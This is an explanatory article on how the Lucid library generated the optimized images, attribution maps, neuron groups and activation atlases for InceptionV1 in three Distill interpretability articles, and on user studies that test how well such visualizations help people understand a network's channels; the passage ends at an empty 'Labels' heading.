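# How Lucid produced the figures in Distill's Feature Visualization, Building Blocks and Activation Atlas articles

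## How Lucid optimized the images in Feature Visualization

Lucid is an open-source Python library for making images that show what the parts of a neural network respond to. It runs on TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework. Its authors used it, or the code it grew from, for four articles in Distill, an online machine-learning journal with interactive diagrams: *Feature Visualization*, by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (November 2017), *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (March 2018), *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (July 2018) and *Activation Atlas* (March 2019).

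The articles mainly study InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, a classifier that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset. It is a stack of layers, with names such as conv2d0 near the input and mixed4a or mixed5b further up. Each layer has many channels, which are feature detectors that the network applies at every position in the image. A neuron is one channel at one position, and its activation is the number it outputs for a given image. At the top of the stack, the network gives every class a score, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. Feature visualization optimizes an image so that a chosen part of the network responds strongly. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), a blog post that announced the first article, described a progression up the layers from edges to textures, patterns and parts of objects.

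*Feature Visualization* came out on 7 November 2017, four months before the public could download Lucid. Alexander Mordvintsev had written the code behind the article's experiments and had already published some of it. He, Chris Olah and Ludwig Schubert then refined that code into the library. The open-source catalogue ecosyste.ms dates Lucid's GitHub repository to 25 January 2018. On 6 March 2018, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) announced Lucid, the second Distill article and a set of Colab notebooks in a blog post that shares the article's title, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. Colab notebooks combine text with code that readers can run on Google's servers from a browser.

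### One call to render_vis

Lucid optimizes images with a function named render_vis. In the first example of Lucid's tutorial notebook, the user gives it the InceptionV1 model and the text `mixed4a_pre_relu:476`, which refers to channel 476 of layer mixed4a, read just before the step that sets negative values to zero. Reading the channel there gives the optimizer a slope to follow even where the channel's final output would be zero. The optimization has three components that a user can change independently. The objective is the quantity to raise, the parameterization is the set of numbers being optimized and the rule that turns them into an image, and the transforms are the distortions that the image has to withstand.

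*Optimization Visualization* (ryanholbrook, 2021), a short script that adapts parts of Lucid's code, makes the loop easy to follow. It starts with random Fourier coefficients close to zero, which are the strengths of waves of different fineness and direction that add up to a picture. A colour image 128 pixels square needs 49,920 coefficients, because each of its three colour channels has 128 × 65 frequencies, each with a real and an imaginary part. The script multiplies each coefficient by a factor that shrinks as the frequency rises, adds up the waves with an inverse Fourier transform, and mixes the colour channels with a fixed matrix. A sigmoid, an S-shaped function, then maps every value into the range from 0 to 1 to produce a valid image, which is almost uniformly grey at first.

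Next the script shifts, scales and rotates this image by small random amounts and runs the network on it as far as the chosen layer. The objective is the average of the channel's activations over all positions. Backpropagation through the network, the distortions and the image-making steps computes the gradient of the objective with respect to the 49,920 numbers. The Adam optimizer then changes these numbers to raise the objective, adapting the step size for each one separately. The network's weights stay fixed.

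Lucid runs 512 optimization steps by default. According to the documentation for Lucent, a PyTorch port of Lucid, the number can be raised with the `thresholds` argument, which lists the steps at which to save an image. The run ends at the largest entry. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert ran 2,560 steps for the article. According to a later Lucid notebook, images from the default run look less saturated than the notebook's header images, and setting `thresholds=[2560]` restores the more saturated look.

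### Objectives

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert preferred optimization to searching a dataset for the photographs that activate a channel most. A photograph contains what drives the channel along with whatever usually accompanies it, and optimization separates the two. Feature Visualization lists five objectives, where *n* is the layer, *x* and *y* the position, *z* the channel and *k* the class.

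| Objective | Quantity to raise | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | layer_n[x, y, z] | One channel at one position |
| Channel | layer_n[:, :, z] | One channel at every position |
| Layer (DeepDream) | layer_n[:, :, :]² | Any strong activation in the layer |
| Class logit | pre_softmax[k] | The class's score before softmax |
| Class probability | softmax[k] | The class's share after softmax |

Most images in the article use the channel objective. DeepDream, the 2015 Google project whose psychedelic pictures started this line of work, used the layer objective.

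Lucid can also optimize a single image for the sum of two objectives. In the tutorial, the objective reached 1,151 for channel 476 alone and 1,785 for channel 465 alone. An image optimized for their sum reached 2,312, about four fifths of the total of the two separate values.

For whole classes the authors favoured logits over probabilities, because in their experience the pictures came out better. The usual explanation follows from the formula for softmax. If $s_k$ is the logit of class *k* and $p_k$ its probability, then

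$$\log p_k = s_k - \log \sum_j e^{s_j}$$

An optimizer can raise the softmax probability of class *k* by adding evidence for that class or by removing evidence for the other 999, and removal is often easier. An image that is only unlike the other classes shows little about class *k*. *Feature Visualization* also suggests that softmax may be hard to optimize through. A reformulation that normally helps with that difficulty, working with the logarithm of the sum above, did no better than raw probabilities. This is weak evidence against the second explanation, but the article doesn't investigate further. It does report that optimizing probabilities works well when a strong learned model of natural images constrains the image.

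### Why plain pixels give noise

Gradient ascent directly on the pixels, the obvious approach, fails however carefully one tunes the learning rate. The image fills with fine, meaningless patterns to which the network still responds strongly. These patterns are closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs made to fool a classifier. Traces of what the channel detects appear if the run goes on long enough, but the noise dominates. A Lucid notebook reproduces the effect on channel 452 of mixed4b with a 64-pixel image, saved at steps 1, 32, 128, 256 and 2,048 and enlarged to make the artifacts visible.

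Olah and his co-authors did not claim to fully explain the high-frequency patterns, but they attributed much of the problem to strided convolutions and pooling. These operations shrink a layer's grid in the forward pass and create a checkerboard in the gradient in the backward pass. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives a small example in which a 2 × 2 filter with the weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 moves over a 16 × 16 image two pixels at a time, and the results are added up. Each pixel is multiplied by exactly one weight, so the gradient is −1 at one pixel in each 2 × 2 block and 1 at the other three, whatever the image contains. An optimizer that follows this gradient adds the pattern to the image. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) attributes much of the problem in ResNet50, a later classifier, to max-pooling, which passes on only the largest value in each small window. Replacing it with average-pooling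 reduced the high-frequency power in the gradients.

Earlier researchers had mostly reduced noise by penalizing fine detail directly, either by penalizing differences between neighbouring pixels or by blurring the image at every step. This also suppresses edges, which are fine detail that a picture needs. The images in Feature Visualization rely on two other methods.

### The Fourier parameterization

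The first remedy changes the variables being optimized but not the objective. Mordvintsev had found in earlier work that normalizing the frequencies in the gradient radically changed the images. Olah reinterpreted this as adaptive gradient ascent in another coordinate system, where the step size adjusts to each frequency. In optimization theory, reshaping the gradient this way is called preconditioning.

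With a fixed step size the algebra is short. Suppose the image is $x = Az$, where $z$ holds the parameters and $A$ is a fixed, invertible matrix. A step of size $\eta$ along the gradient with respect to $z$ moves the image by

$$\Delta x = \eta\, A A^{\top} \nabla_x L$$

where $L$ is the objective. Every image that was reachable before is still reachable, and the peaks of $L$ are where they were. Only the direction and speed of travel have changed.

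*Feature Visualization* recommends, as a good first choice of $A$, one that makes the parameters of natural images uncorrelated and equal in scale. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, in roughly the same way everywhere in a picture, and the Fourier basis removes this kind of correlation. Scaling then gives all frequencies equal energy. Natural images have far more energy in coarse waves than in fine ones, so the scaling factor falls as frequency rises. In ryanholbrook's script the factor is proportional to one over the frequency, so for a 128-pixel image it is 64 times larger for the coarsest waves than for stripes one pixel wide. Adam tends to change all its parameters by similar amounts, at least early in a run, so coarse structure grows much faster than fine structure. *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures* (2025), which still uses this parameterization, also describes the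 effect as a lower effective learning rate for high frequencies.

The red, green and blue values of a pixel also rise and fall together. "Feature Visualization" reports measuring this correlation in the training set and removing it with a Cholesky decomposition, which factors a covariance matrix $C$ into $LL^{\top}$ with $L$ triangular. Lucid's code instead contains a ready-made 3 × 3 matrix that is not triangular and whose name refers to another factorization, the singular value decomposition. A 2020 Stack Overflow thread, *how to calculate correlation of colours in a dataset*, pointed out this difference. One participant, Alexander Chebykin, multiplied the matrix out and recovered the covariance he had measured himself, up to a constant. Either factorization removes the correlation. Under plain gradient ascent, both would give identical steps, because the steps depend on the colour matrix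 $A$ only through $AA^{\top}$. Adam treats each coordinate separately, so the choice could slightly change the pictures.

Filtering the gradient itself, the older form of the idea, is also still in use. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies it to diffusion models, which generate images. At each step, it divides the gradient's spectrum by frequency before updating.

### Transformation robustness

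The second remedy, unlike the first, changes the objective. Before each step, Lucid randomly distorts the image, and the objective is the channel's response to the distorted copy. A pattern that depends on the exact position of every pixel loses its effect after a shift of one or two pixels, while an eye or a patch of fur still activates the channel.

For the article, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used Adam at a learning rate of 0.05 for 2,560 steps in the decorrelated Fourier space, unless they noted otherwise. At every step they applied these transformations in this order:

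1. Pad the image by 16 pixels, to avoid artifacts at the edges.
2. Jitter it, that is, shift it at random, by up to 16 pixels.
3. Scale it by 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05.
4. Rotate it by a whole number of degrees between −5 and 5.
5. Jitter it again by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop the padding.

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, wrote both remedies as one formula:

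$$z^{*} = \arg\max_{z}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[L\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(w \odot z))\big)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ is the inverse Fourier transform, $w$ contains the frequency factors that multiply the coefficients $z$ elementwise, and $\tau$ is a random transformation over which the objective is averaged. The finished image is $\mathcal{F}^{-1}(w \odot z^{*})$.

### Scores from the tutorial notebook

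The tutorial for Lucid lets a reader switch the remedies on and off, and prints the objective at step 512.

| Channel of mixed4a | Setting | Objective at step 512 |
|---|---|---|
| 476 | No transformations | 2,420 |
| 476 | Jitter of 2 pixels | 1,853 |
| 476 | Full set of transformations | 1,196 |
| 476 | Lucid's default transformations | 1,151 |
| 2 | Plain pixels | 809 |
| 2 | Fourier, colours decorrelated | 1,191 |

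The full set of transformations pads the image by 16 pixels, jitters it by 8, scales it by a factor of 0.80 to 1.19, rotates it by up to 10 degrees (mostly by 2 or less) and jitters it again by 2. This halves the score for channel 476, but the transformations are meant to make the picture better. The objective measures how strongly the channel responds, not whether a person could recognize anything in the image. Without transformations, the optimizer can add brittle fine patterns that greatly raise the activation. Distorting the image prevents this. The score is also computed on the distorted copy, so runs with and without transformations measure different things as well as producing different images.

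Channel 2 gives a cleaner comparison because both runs use the default transformations, so they have the same objective and differ only in parameterization. The Fourier parameterization scores 47 percent higher after the same number of steps.

Each of these results comes from a single run with a random starting point. Lucid's interpolation notebook optimizes channel 476 twice more at default settings and reaches 1,281 and 1,235, compared with 1,151 in the tutorial. The 45-point gap between the full set and the defaults is well within this variation between runs. The fall from 2,420 to 1,196 is far too large to be chance. The 382-point difference between the two channel 2 runs also looks too large to be chance, but nobody reported repeat runs for that channel.

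### Faster, or somewhere else

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert could not tell whether their parameterization only speeds up optimization or also changes the resulting image. Ordinary gradient ascent on pixels kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, so it had not converged and might have reached the same image with more steps. However, when they turned off all other regularization, the new parameterization still seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns. They also cautioned that the methods are hard to compare fairly because each has its own settings to tune.

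In theory, changing the parameterization should lead the optimizer to different endpoints. An objective like this has many local peaks, each with a basin of attraction, the region of starting points from which the optimizer climbs to that peak. Stretching the coordinates leaves the peaks in place but reshapes the basins. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* treats this as a known effect of changing parameterization, while *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) calls it a potential one. Neither paper shows how much of the improvement in these images comes from it.

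The Fourier method seems to suppress noise less well in newer networks. Fel and colleagues used it to visualize all 1,000 ImageNet classes in a vision transformer, a more recent kind of classifier, and found that the images had, on average, much more high-frequency energy than real photographs. They saw no such excess in older networks such as VGG, and suggested that in very deep models the fine patterns eventually appear despite the parameterization. That is what one would expect if the parameterization slows noise down without preventing it. Fel and colleagues' own method prevents the excess by fixing the strength of every frequency at its average in natural images and optimizing only the phases, which determine where the waves line up.

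The distinction matters little in practice for a run that stops after 512 or 2,560 steps, because the optimizer has not converged and the picture depends on the parameterization either way.

### Diversity

Optimizing a channel usually produces one kind of picture, even if the channel responds to several. Mordvintsev's answer, which Olah refined, was to optimize a batch of images together and add a term that pushes them apart. It borrows from style transfer, a technique for repainting one image in the manner of another. For each image one computes a Gram matrix $G$, whose entry for channels $i$ and $j$ is

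$$G_{i,j} = \sum_{x,y} \text{layer}_n[x,y,i] \cdot \text{layer}_n[x,y,j]$$

The entry is large when the two channels are active in the same places. Because the sum runs over all positions, the matrix records which features occur together and discards where they occur, so moving the same ball to another corner gains almost nothing. The diversity term compares the matrices of every pair of images. Write the matrix of image $a$ out as one long vector, divide that vector by its own length, and call the result $g_a$. The term is then

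$$D = -2\sum_{a<b} g_a \cdot g_b$$

Each product is a cosine similarity, which equals 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. The factor of 2 comes from the article's sum, which includes every pair in both orders. Lucid maximizes the term together with the ordinary objective.

The article's clearest example of diverse images is for channel 9 of mixed5a, where they show several types of ball. The Lucid notebook that reproduces this example optimizes four images at once and subtracts 100 times their similarity from the channel objective. Users can change the factor of 100 to adjust how strongly similarity is penalized.

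Generating diverse images can also correct a wrong interpretation of a channel. The single optimized image for channel 143 of mixed4a has eyes and downward curves, so a viewer might well conclude that the channel detects the tops of dogs' heads. But some of the diverse images have no eyes, and one has upward curves, so the channel more likely detects fur texture. Photographs from the dataset broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

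Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert acknowledged weaknesses in optimizing for diverse images. The pressure to make the images differ can introduce unrelated details, such as eyes, and it does not divide a category the way a person would. The ball images, for example, do not separate neatly into footballs, golf balls and tennis balls. Some channels also have no single theme to divide. The diverse images for channel 55 of mixed4e show cats, foxes and cars.

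## How Building Blocks turned activations into interactive figures

The images in *Feature Visualization* show what a channel responds to in general, but not which channels respond to a particular photograph or how those responses affect the network's output. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and five co-authors combined the optimized images with the activations from one photograph at a time. Their main example shows a puppy and a kitten, which match the ImageNet classes Labrador retriever and tiger cat.

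### The cube of activations

For a photograph 224 pixels square, layer mixed4d of InceptionV1 outputs a three-dimensional array of activations, which Building Blocks calls a cube. It is 14 positions wide, 14 positions high and 528 channels deep, so it holds 103,488 numbers. Nobody can read that many, and each type of figure in the article divides the cube differently.

| Slice | What it contains in mixed4d | Figure |
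|---|---|---|
| Neuron | One number | Semantic dictionary |
| Position | The activation vector: 528 channels at one place | Activation grid, position attribution |
| Channel | One channel at all 196 positions | Channel attribution |
| Group | A weighted combination of positions and channels | Neuron groups |

Slicing by position mixes everything the network detects at that place. Slicing by channel and adding up the result loses where the channel responded. Single neurons keep both kinds of information, but there are too many to look through, so Building Blocks also computes groups of neurons.

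### Semantic dictionaries

An activation means little on its own, even to an expert. Olah and Satyanarayan gave the example "neuron 538 fired a little bit". A semantic dictionary replaces the channel's number with an optimized image of what the channel responds to, and sorts these icons by activation. For the example photograph, some icons resemble floppy ears, dog snouts or fur. Building Blocks uses pictures rather than words because a single label would hide the differences between InceptionV1's several floppy-ear detectors, which vary in the droopiness and length of the ear and in its surroundings.

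A channel's icon is the same for every photograph, so Building Blocks uses icons made in advance. It packs the icons for each layer into one large sheet, called a spritemap. The published sheets cover eight layers, from mixed3a to mixed5a, and took a few hours of GPU time to make. With these sheets, Lucid's notebook on semantic dictionaries only has to run the photograph through the network once. It keeps the four strongest channels and their activations at each position.

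The browser then calculates each icon's position in the sheet. The sheet for mixed4a has 22 columns of icons, each 110 pixels wide. Channel 476 is in row 21 and column 14, counting from zero, because 476 = 21 × 22 + 14. To show that icon, the page shifts the sheet 1,540 pixels to the left and 2,310 pixels up behind a window the size of one icon. A grey bar under the icon shows the activation and is as tall as the icon when the activation is 1,000.

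### Activation grids

A semantic dictionary shows the channels at one position separately, while an activation grid covers the whole photograph with one image for each activation vector. Because these images depend on the photograph, Lucid has to optimize new ones for each photograph. The objective for each image is the dot product of the photograph's activation vector and the activations that the new image produces, which rewards the image for activating the same channels in similar proportions.

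Lucid's *Activation Grids*, a notebook, first does this in the simplest way, by optimizing 196 independent images in a single batch. This has two drawbacks. Neighbouring images may not match, so that some dog snouts face left and others right, and large grids can use up the computer's memory. A second version in the same notebook deals with both. It sorts the activation vectors into six overlapping groups and builds the image for position $i$ from

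$$0.7\,u_i + 0.5\sum_{j=1}^{6} w_{ij}\,g_j$$

where $u_i$ belongs to that position alone, $g_j$ is a raw image shared by the whole group $j$, and $w_{ij}$ is the strength of group $j$ at that position. Similar vectors thus share much of their image, although $u_i$ still allows each one to become any picture at all. To save memory, the code optimizes a random 64 of the 196 images at each step. Over the 1,024 steps of the example, each image gets about 334 turns.

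The finished grid shows which features the network detected but not how strongly. In its diagrams, Building Blocks therefore scales the area of each cell by the length of the cell's activation vector. It also places grids for several layers side by side, so a reader can follow the change from edges in the lower layers to ears, snouts and legs in the higher ones.

### Attribution

Detecting a floppy ear is one thing, and using it to choose a class is another. Attribution estimates how much an activation contributed to a later value, such as a logit. Olah and Satyanarayan used a linear approximation, which multiplies each activation by the gradient, the rate at which the logit rises as that activation rises. If $a_{x,y,c}$ is the activation of channel $c$ at position $(x, y)$ and $s_k$ is the logit of class $k$, the attribution for the position is

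$$R_{x,y} = \sum_c a_{x,y,c}\,\frac{\partial s_k}{\partial a_{x,y,c}}$$

Suppose a position has three channels with activations 2, 0 and 3, and the gradients are 0.5, 1 and −0.2. The attribution is 2 × 0.5 + 0 × 1 + 3 × (−0.2) = 0.4. The second channel has the largest gradient but contributes nothing because its activation is 0. The third has the largest activation, but it contributes −0.6, which lowers the class's score. If the rest of the network were linear, setting all three activations to zero would lower the logit by exactly 0.4.

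Channel attribution sums the same products over positions instead of channels. Replacing the logit with an activation in a later layer traces influence from one hidden layer to another. The article's diagrams use all of these forms of attribution. Pointing at a position shows the classes it supports most, and pointing at a channel shows where in the photograph it is active. Clicking on a channel shows which channels in lower layers contributed most to it and which channels in higher layers it supports most.

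In the backward pass, max-pooling sends the whole gradient to the largest input in each window, which fills the position maps with the same noise and checkerboards that affect optimization on plain pixels. Building Blocks instead shares the gradient among the inputs in proportion to their activations. In a window with activations 3, 1, 0 and 0, a gradient of 1 becomes 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0 instead of 1, 0, 0 and 0. Building Blocks also cancels out the remaining checkerboard. These changes make the maps easier to read, but the maps no longer use the network's exact gradient.

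### Neuron groups

To compute groups, one first flattens the cube into a matrix $A$ with 196 rows, one for each position, and 528 columns, one for each channel. Non-negative matrix factorization then looks for two smaller matrices with no negative entries such that

$$A \approx SC$$

With six groups, $S$ has 196 rows and 6 columns and records where each group is active. $C$ has 6 rows and 528 columns and records how strongly each channel belongs to each group. Restricting both matrices to non-negative values suits the activations, which are never negative. The restriction makes the approximation less accurate for a given number of groups, but Building Blocks reports that in practice the groups are more independent and meaningful.

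Lucid's notebook on neuron groups runs the factorization with scikit-learn, a standard Python library, and orders the groups from left to right by where they peak in the photograph. It then optimizes an icon for each group's row of $C$. The group's attribution is the sum of its share of the activations multiplied by the gradients, without the smoothing used for the position maps. For the puppy and kitten, the notebook prints these scores:

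| Group, left to right | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labrador retriever | 3.75 | 3.76 | −1.20 | 0.71 | −0.53 | −2.12 |
| Tiger cat | −0.51 | −0.31 | −1.98 | 0.68 | 1.18 | 0.77 |
| Difference | 4.25 | 4.07 | 0.78 | 0.04 | −1.71 | −2.89 |

The difference between the two logits matters most because it alone determines the relative probability of the two classes. Groups 1 and 2 strongly favour the Labrador, and groups 5 and 6 favour the cat. Group 4 raises both logits by almost the same amount, so it barely changes their relative probability. Group 3 lowers both logits, but lowers the cat's more.

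The groups describe one photograph and have to be computed again for the next. Their meaning also depends on which matrix is factorized. Groups from activations summarize what the network detected, groups from gradients summarize what would change its answer, and groups from attributions summarize what caused the answer. For diagrams that span several layers, the authors wanted groups in a lower layer to combine naturally into groups in a higher one. They split each activation into one entry per higher-layer group, in proportion to the size of its attribution to that group, and factorized the enlarged matrix. They were not confident that this was the best method.

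Non-negative factorization did badly in a later comparison on a different task. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, built a bank of artificial edge filters that varied in frequency, angle and phase, and tried to recover those three properties from the filters' activations. Independent component analysis recovered all three, and non-negative factorization recovered none. They were looking for directions that hold across many images, whereas the groups in Building Blocks only have to summarize a single image.

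### What Python computed and what the browser displayed

In the notebooks, Python does all the work that involves the network, InceptionV1: it computes the activations, optimized images, factorization and attributions. It passes the results to small components written in Svelte, a framework for interactive web pages. The component for semantic dictionaries receives the photograph, the address of the spritemap and a list of the four strongest channels at each position. When the reader points at a different position, it looks up that position's entry in the list. The component for neuron groups receives ready-made icons and maps, and lays a group's map over the photograph when the reader points at its icon.

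The diagrams in the article probably worked the same way, because Ludwig Schubert built distributed workflows to generate them, spreading the computation over many machines. Chris Olah and Arvind Satyanarayan credited the earliest interface demonstrations to Alexander Mordvintsev, who combined feature visualizations, activations and dimensionality reduction in 2015. Olah generalized this work in early 2017, added attribution, and wrote most of the code for attribution and factorization. Katherine Ye made the first prototypes for position attribution, and Ian Johnson built the diagram that connects neuron groups across layers. Satyanarayan created most of the final interfaces, with design help from Shan Carter.

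### Whether attribution is reliable

Building Blocks names two premises that its figures depend on. The first is that neurons mean roughly the same thing in different photographs and that feature visualization shows this meaning accurately. The second is that attribution makes sense at all and that existing attribution methods can be trusted.

Building Blocks acknowledged recent evidence that many attribution methods were unreliable, and it raised a possible flaw in the idea of attribution itself. If an output is the product of two activations, 2 and 3, setting either one to zero lowers the output by 6, and removing the other then changes nothing. Whichever activation is removed first therefore gets all the credit. Activation times gradient assigns 6 to each, for a total of 12, twice the actual output.

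Building Blocks defends the approximation for adjacent layers on the grounds that their relationship is almost linear. For layers further apart, it relies on the authors' experience that attribution from the output to high-level features was much more consistent than attribution to the input, and concludes that such interactions did not dominate. This second argument is much weaker than the first, and the article gives no measurements to support it. Many of the article's diagrams attribute a logit to a layer well below it, where only the second argument applies.

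Researchers still use the formula close to the output. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) multiplied activations by gradients to find the features that mattered most to a classifier's prediction. They did this in the last layer of each network, with a linear classifier on top, where the approximation should work best.

### Whether the icons show what channels respond to

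Olah and Satyanarayan supported the first premise with three checks from the work on *Feature Visualization*. They had optimized images without a learned model of natural pictures, so whatever appeared in an image was there because it activated the neuron. They had also looked at photographs that activated each neuron to different degrees, and they had generated diverse images. Many neurons passed these checks, but others, which researchers call polysemantic, responded to a mixture of unrelated ideas, such as cats and cars. A semantic dictionary has a single icon for each channel, so if a channel responds to both, a picture of car parts could appear over a kitten.

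Building Blocks suggests showing diverse images for such neurons, or rotating the dictionary so that each entry is a combination of channels with a clearer meaning. It also argues that a detector can be useful to think about even if it sometimes misfires. But its examples came from InceptionV1, a favourable case that the authors chose because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful, though they did not know why.

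Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well optimized images help people predict what activates a channel. Participants saw nine reference images that strongly activated a channel of InceptionV1 and nine that activated it very weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs also activated it strongly, where guessing would give 50 percent. Ten participants were right 82 percent of the time with optimized references and 92 percent with ordinary photographs. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. In a second experiment with 23 participants, the scores were 72 percent with optimized references and 91 percent with photographs. Experts did no better than lay people, and the results for hand-picked channels were not significantly better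 than for random ones.

In one condition, which more closely resembles a semantic dictionary, participants saw only one strongly activating image. They scored about 65 percent when it was an optimized image and 73 percent when it was a photograph. An icon therefore carries some information, but much less than its vividness suggests. Interpreting icons in a real semantic dictionary is probably harder, since Borowski and colleagues drew the test photographs from the two extremes of each channel's activation to give participants the best chance.

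Defenders of optimized images could reply that photographs had an unfair advantage because the test images were also photographs. They could add that optimization is supposed to isolate what causes a channel to respond, which this task did not measure. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues addressed the second point with an experiment in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel, made two copies, and covered a different 90-pixel square in each. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more.

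The results come from 250 crowdsourced participants who passed the researchers' quality checks, 50 in each of five conditions. They scored about 67 percent with optimized images, 66 to 67 percent with other kinds of references, including photographs, and 60 percent with no references. Two of the researchers took the test and did only slightly better. Always choosing the copy that left the main object visible would have scored 63 percent. The optimized images helped, but Zimmermann and colleagues found no sign of the special causal information that was the main reason for preferring them. The square patches limited how precisely they could test this, since a patch may cover the important detail along with much else.

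Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) asked in *Don't trust your eyes* whether an optimized image has to reflect what a network does with photographs. They altered networks so that feature visualization produced arbitrary pictures, such as the Mona Lisa, while the classification of photographs stayed almost exactly the same. In the first two thirds of the layers of an ordinary InceptionV1, they found that an image optimized for a class produced activations no more like those of photographs of that class than photographs of other classes did. They also proved that one can generally infer little about a function's other values from the input that maximizes it. They advised using feature visualization to explore a network, not to confirm a hypothesis, and looking at real photographs as well. The InceptionV1 test used images optimized for whole classes, so it applies only indirectly to the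 hidden channels in a semantic dictionary.

The most recent work also casts some doubt on the earlier scores. Colin and colleagues repeated the two-photograph task with two newer networks, but replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the range, which reveal almost nothing about the feature. Participants should have scored 50 percent, but they scored 60.0 percent for one network and 53.6 percent for the other, apparently by using the weakly activating references to rule out the wrong answer. The same effect may have raised the 82 and 92 percent that Borowski and colleagues measured, but not their single-image results, because those participants saw no weakly activating references.

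Colin and colleagues also stopped testing individual neurons, because so many are polysemantic. They used sparse autoencoders, which learn a large set of directions from a network's activations and describe each activation vector with only a few of them. This resembles the rotated dictionary that Olah and Satyanarayan had proposed. The autoencoders learned their directions from about 1.28 million images. For each feature, participants saw an optimized image, nine photographs and nine heatmaps, then either clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph or described the feature in words.

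The 377 participants whose answers counted scored between 71 and 86 in the clicking task, where chance is 50, depending on which of six vision transformers the features came from. So people can often locate these features, but the study doesn't show how much the optimized image helped, since everyone also saw the photographs. Participants' confidence didn't match their accuracy either. They felt surest when describing the features of a network called DINOv2, which came last both in the clicking task and in how well different people's descriptions agreed.

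## How Activation Atlas mapped a million activations

An activation grid for one photograph can show that InceptionV1 detected a floppy ear at one position, but not what else the network can detect, and nobody could look through and remember a million grids. In *Activation Atlas*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) combined activations from a million photographs into one map per layer.

Two simpler kinds of overview existed before the activation atlas. A sheet with one icon per channel covers a whole layer, but it shows channels separately, and they rarely act alone. Carter and colleagues compared channels to the 26 letters of English, which reveal far less about what people can express than its common words do. In 2014, Andrej Karpathy arranged photographs by their activations. His map shows which photographs produce similar activations, but viewers have to guess which features the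 photographs share. An activation atlas keeps this kind of arrangement but fills it with optimized images.

### From photographs to cells

The pipeline starts with a million random photographs from ImageNet's training set. From each one, the code keeps the activation vector at a single random position, avoiding the edges because boundary effects interfere there. For layer mixed4c, this gives a million vectors of 512 numbers each.

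The atlas leaves out any combination of channels that no photograph in the sample activates, even if the network could represent it. Carter and colleagues used the training set because they wanted to see what the network had learned to recognize. They found that 100,000 vectors were often enough.

Next, an algorithm called UMAP, introduced the year before in *UMAP* (2018), gives each vector a place on a flat map. It estimates which vectors are neighbours in the original 512 dimensions, then moves the points around the plane until roughly the same ones are neighbours there. Ghojogh, Ghodsi and Karray (2021) call this family of methods neighbour embedding in *Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection (UMAP) and its Variants*. Nearby points usually have similar activations, but the distance between two far-apart regions means little, because two dimensions cannot preserve everything. A different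 setting for the number of neighbours, or a different algorithm, can produce a different map from the same vectors.

The code then lays a grid over the map and averages the vectors in each cell. *Simple Activation Atlas*, a Lucid notebook that makes a small atlas, sorts 100,000 vectors into a 20 × 20 grid, an average of 250 per cell. It leaves cells with ten or fewer vectors blank. In the article's figures, the size of an icon can also show how many vectors its cell contains.

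Grid size is as arbitrary as the width of the bars in a histogram, and cells that are too large can hide a feature by averaging it with others. For some figures, Carter and colleagues therefore tied the grid to the zoom level, so that zooming in splits the cells. They also tried three standard clustering algorithms in place of the grid: k-means, spherical k-means and DBSCAN. Clustering groups vectors by their closeness in the original space, so its averages lie near activations that the network really produces, which grid cells do not guarantee. However, Carter and colleagues judged the resulting images by eye and found them worse and harder to interpret. They also preferred the grid because it keeps its layout when the viewer zooms. The whole process takes between several minutes and several hours.

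### An objective that emphasizes direction

Each average vector now needs an image. Lucid optimizes it with transformation robustness, as in *Feature Visualization*, but with a modified objective. Carter and colleagues multiplied the dot product used for activation grids, $h \cdot v$, by a power of the cosine of the angle $\theta$ between the new image's activations $h$ and the target $v$:

$$\frac{(h \cdot v)^{n+1}}{(|h|\,|v|)^{n}} = (h \cdot v)\cos^{n}\theta$$

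A two-channel layer is enough to show the effect. The target here is $v = (1, 0)$, the first channel alone. One image activates both channels equally, and another activates only the first channel, a little less strongly than the other image does.

| Activations *h* | Plain dot product | *n* = 1 | *n* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 5 | 3.5 | 1.25 |
| (4, 0) | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The plain dot product gives the first image a higher score, although half of what it shows has nothing to do with the target. With *n* = 1 the second image scores higher, and with *n* = 4, the notebook's value, it scores much higher. The cosine alone would not work either, because it ignores the size of *h*, so an image that barely activates the layer could still score highly. Hamblin, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Optimizing For Possible Feature Combinations in Discriminative Vision Models*, gave this reason for using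 the combined formula, also with a power of 4, to test which pairs of InceptionV1 neurons an image can activate together.

Lucid can also whiten the activations, which corrects for some channels usually being much more active than others and for many channels rising and falling together. The notebook computes a matrix $C$ of the average products of every pair of channels, and replaces the target $v$ with $C^{-1}v$. Suppose one channel's activations are typically about 10 and another's about 1. Ignoring any correlation between them, $C$ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal, and the target (10, 1) becomes (0.1, 1). The objective now gives more weight to the channel that is usually less active. This may keep features common to most photographs from dominating every icon, though that is a guess. Carter and colleagues observed that whitening can improve the images and wrote that they did not yet fully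 understand why.

### Labels

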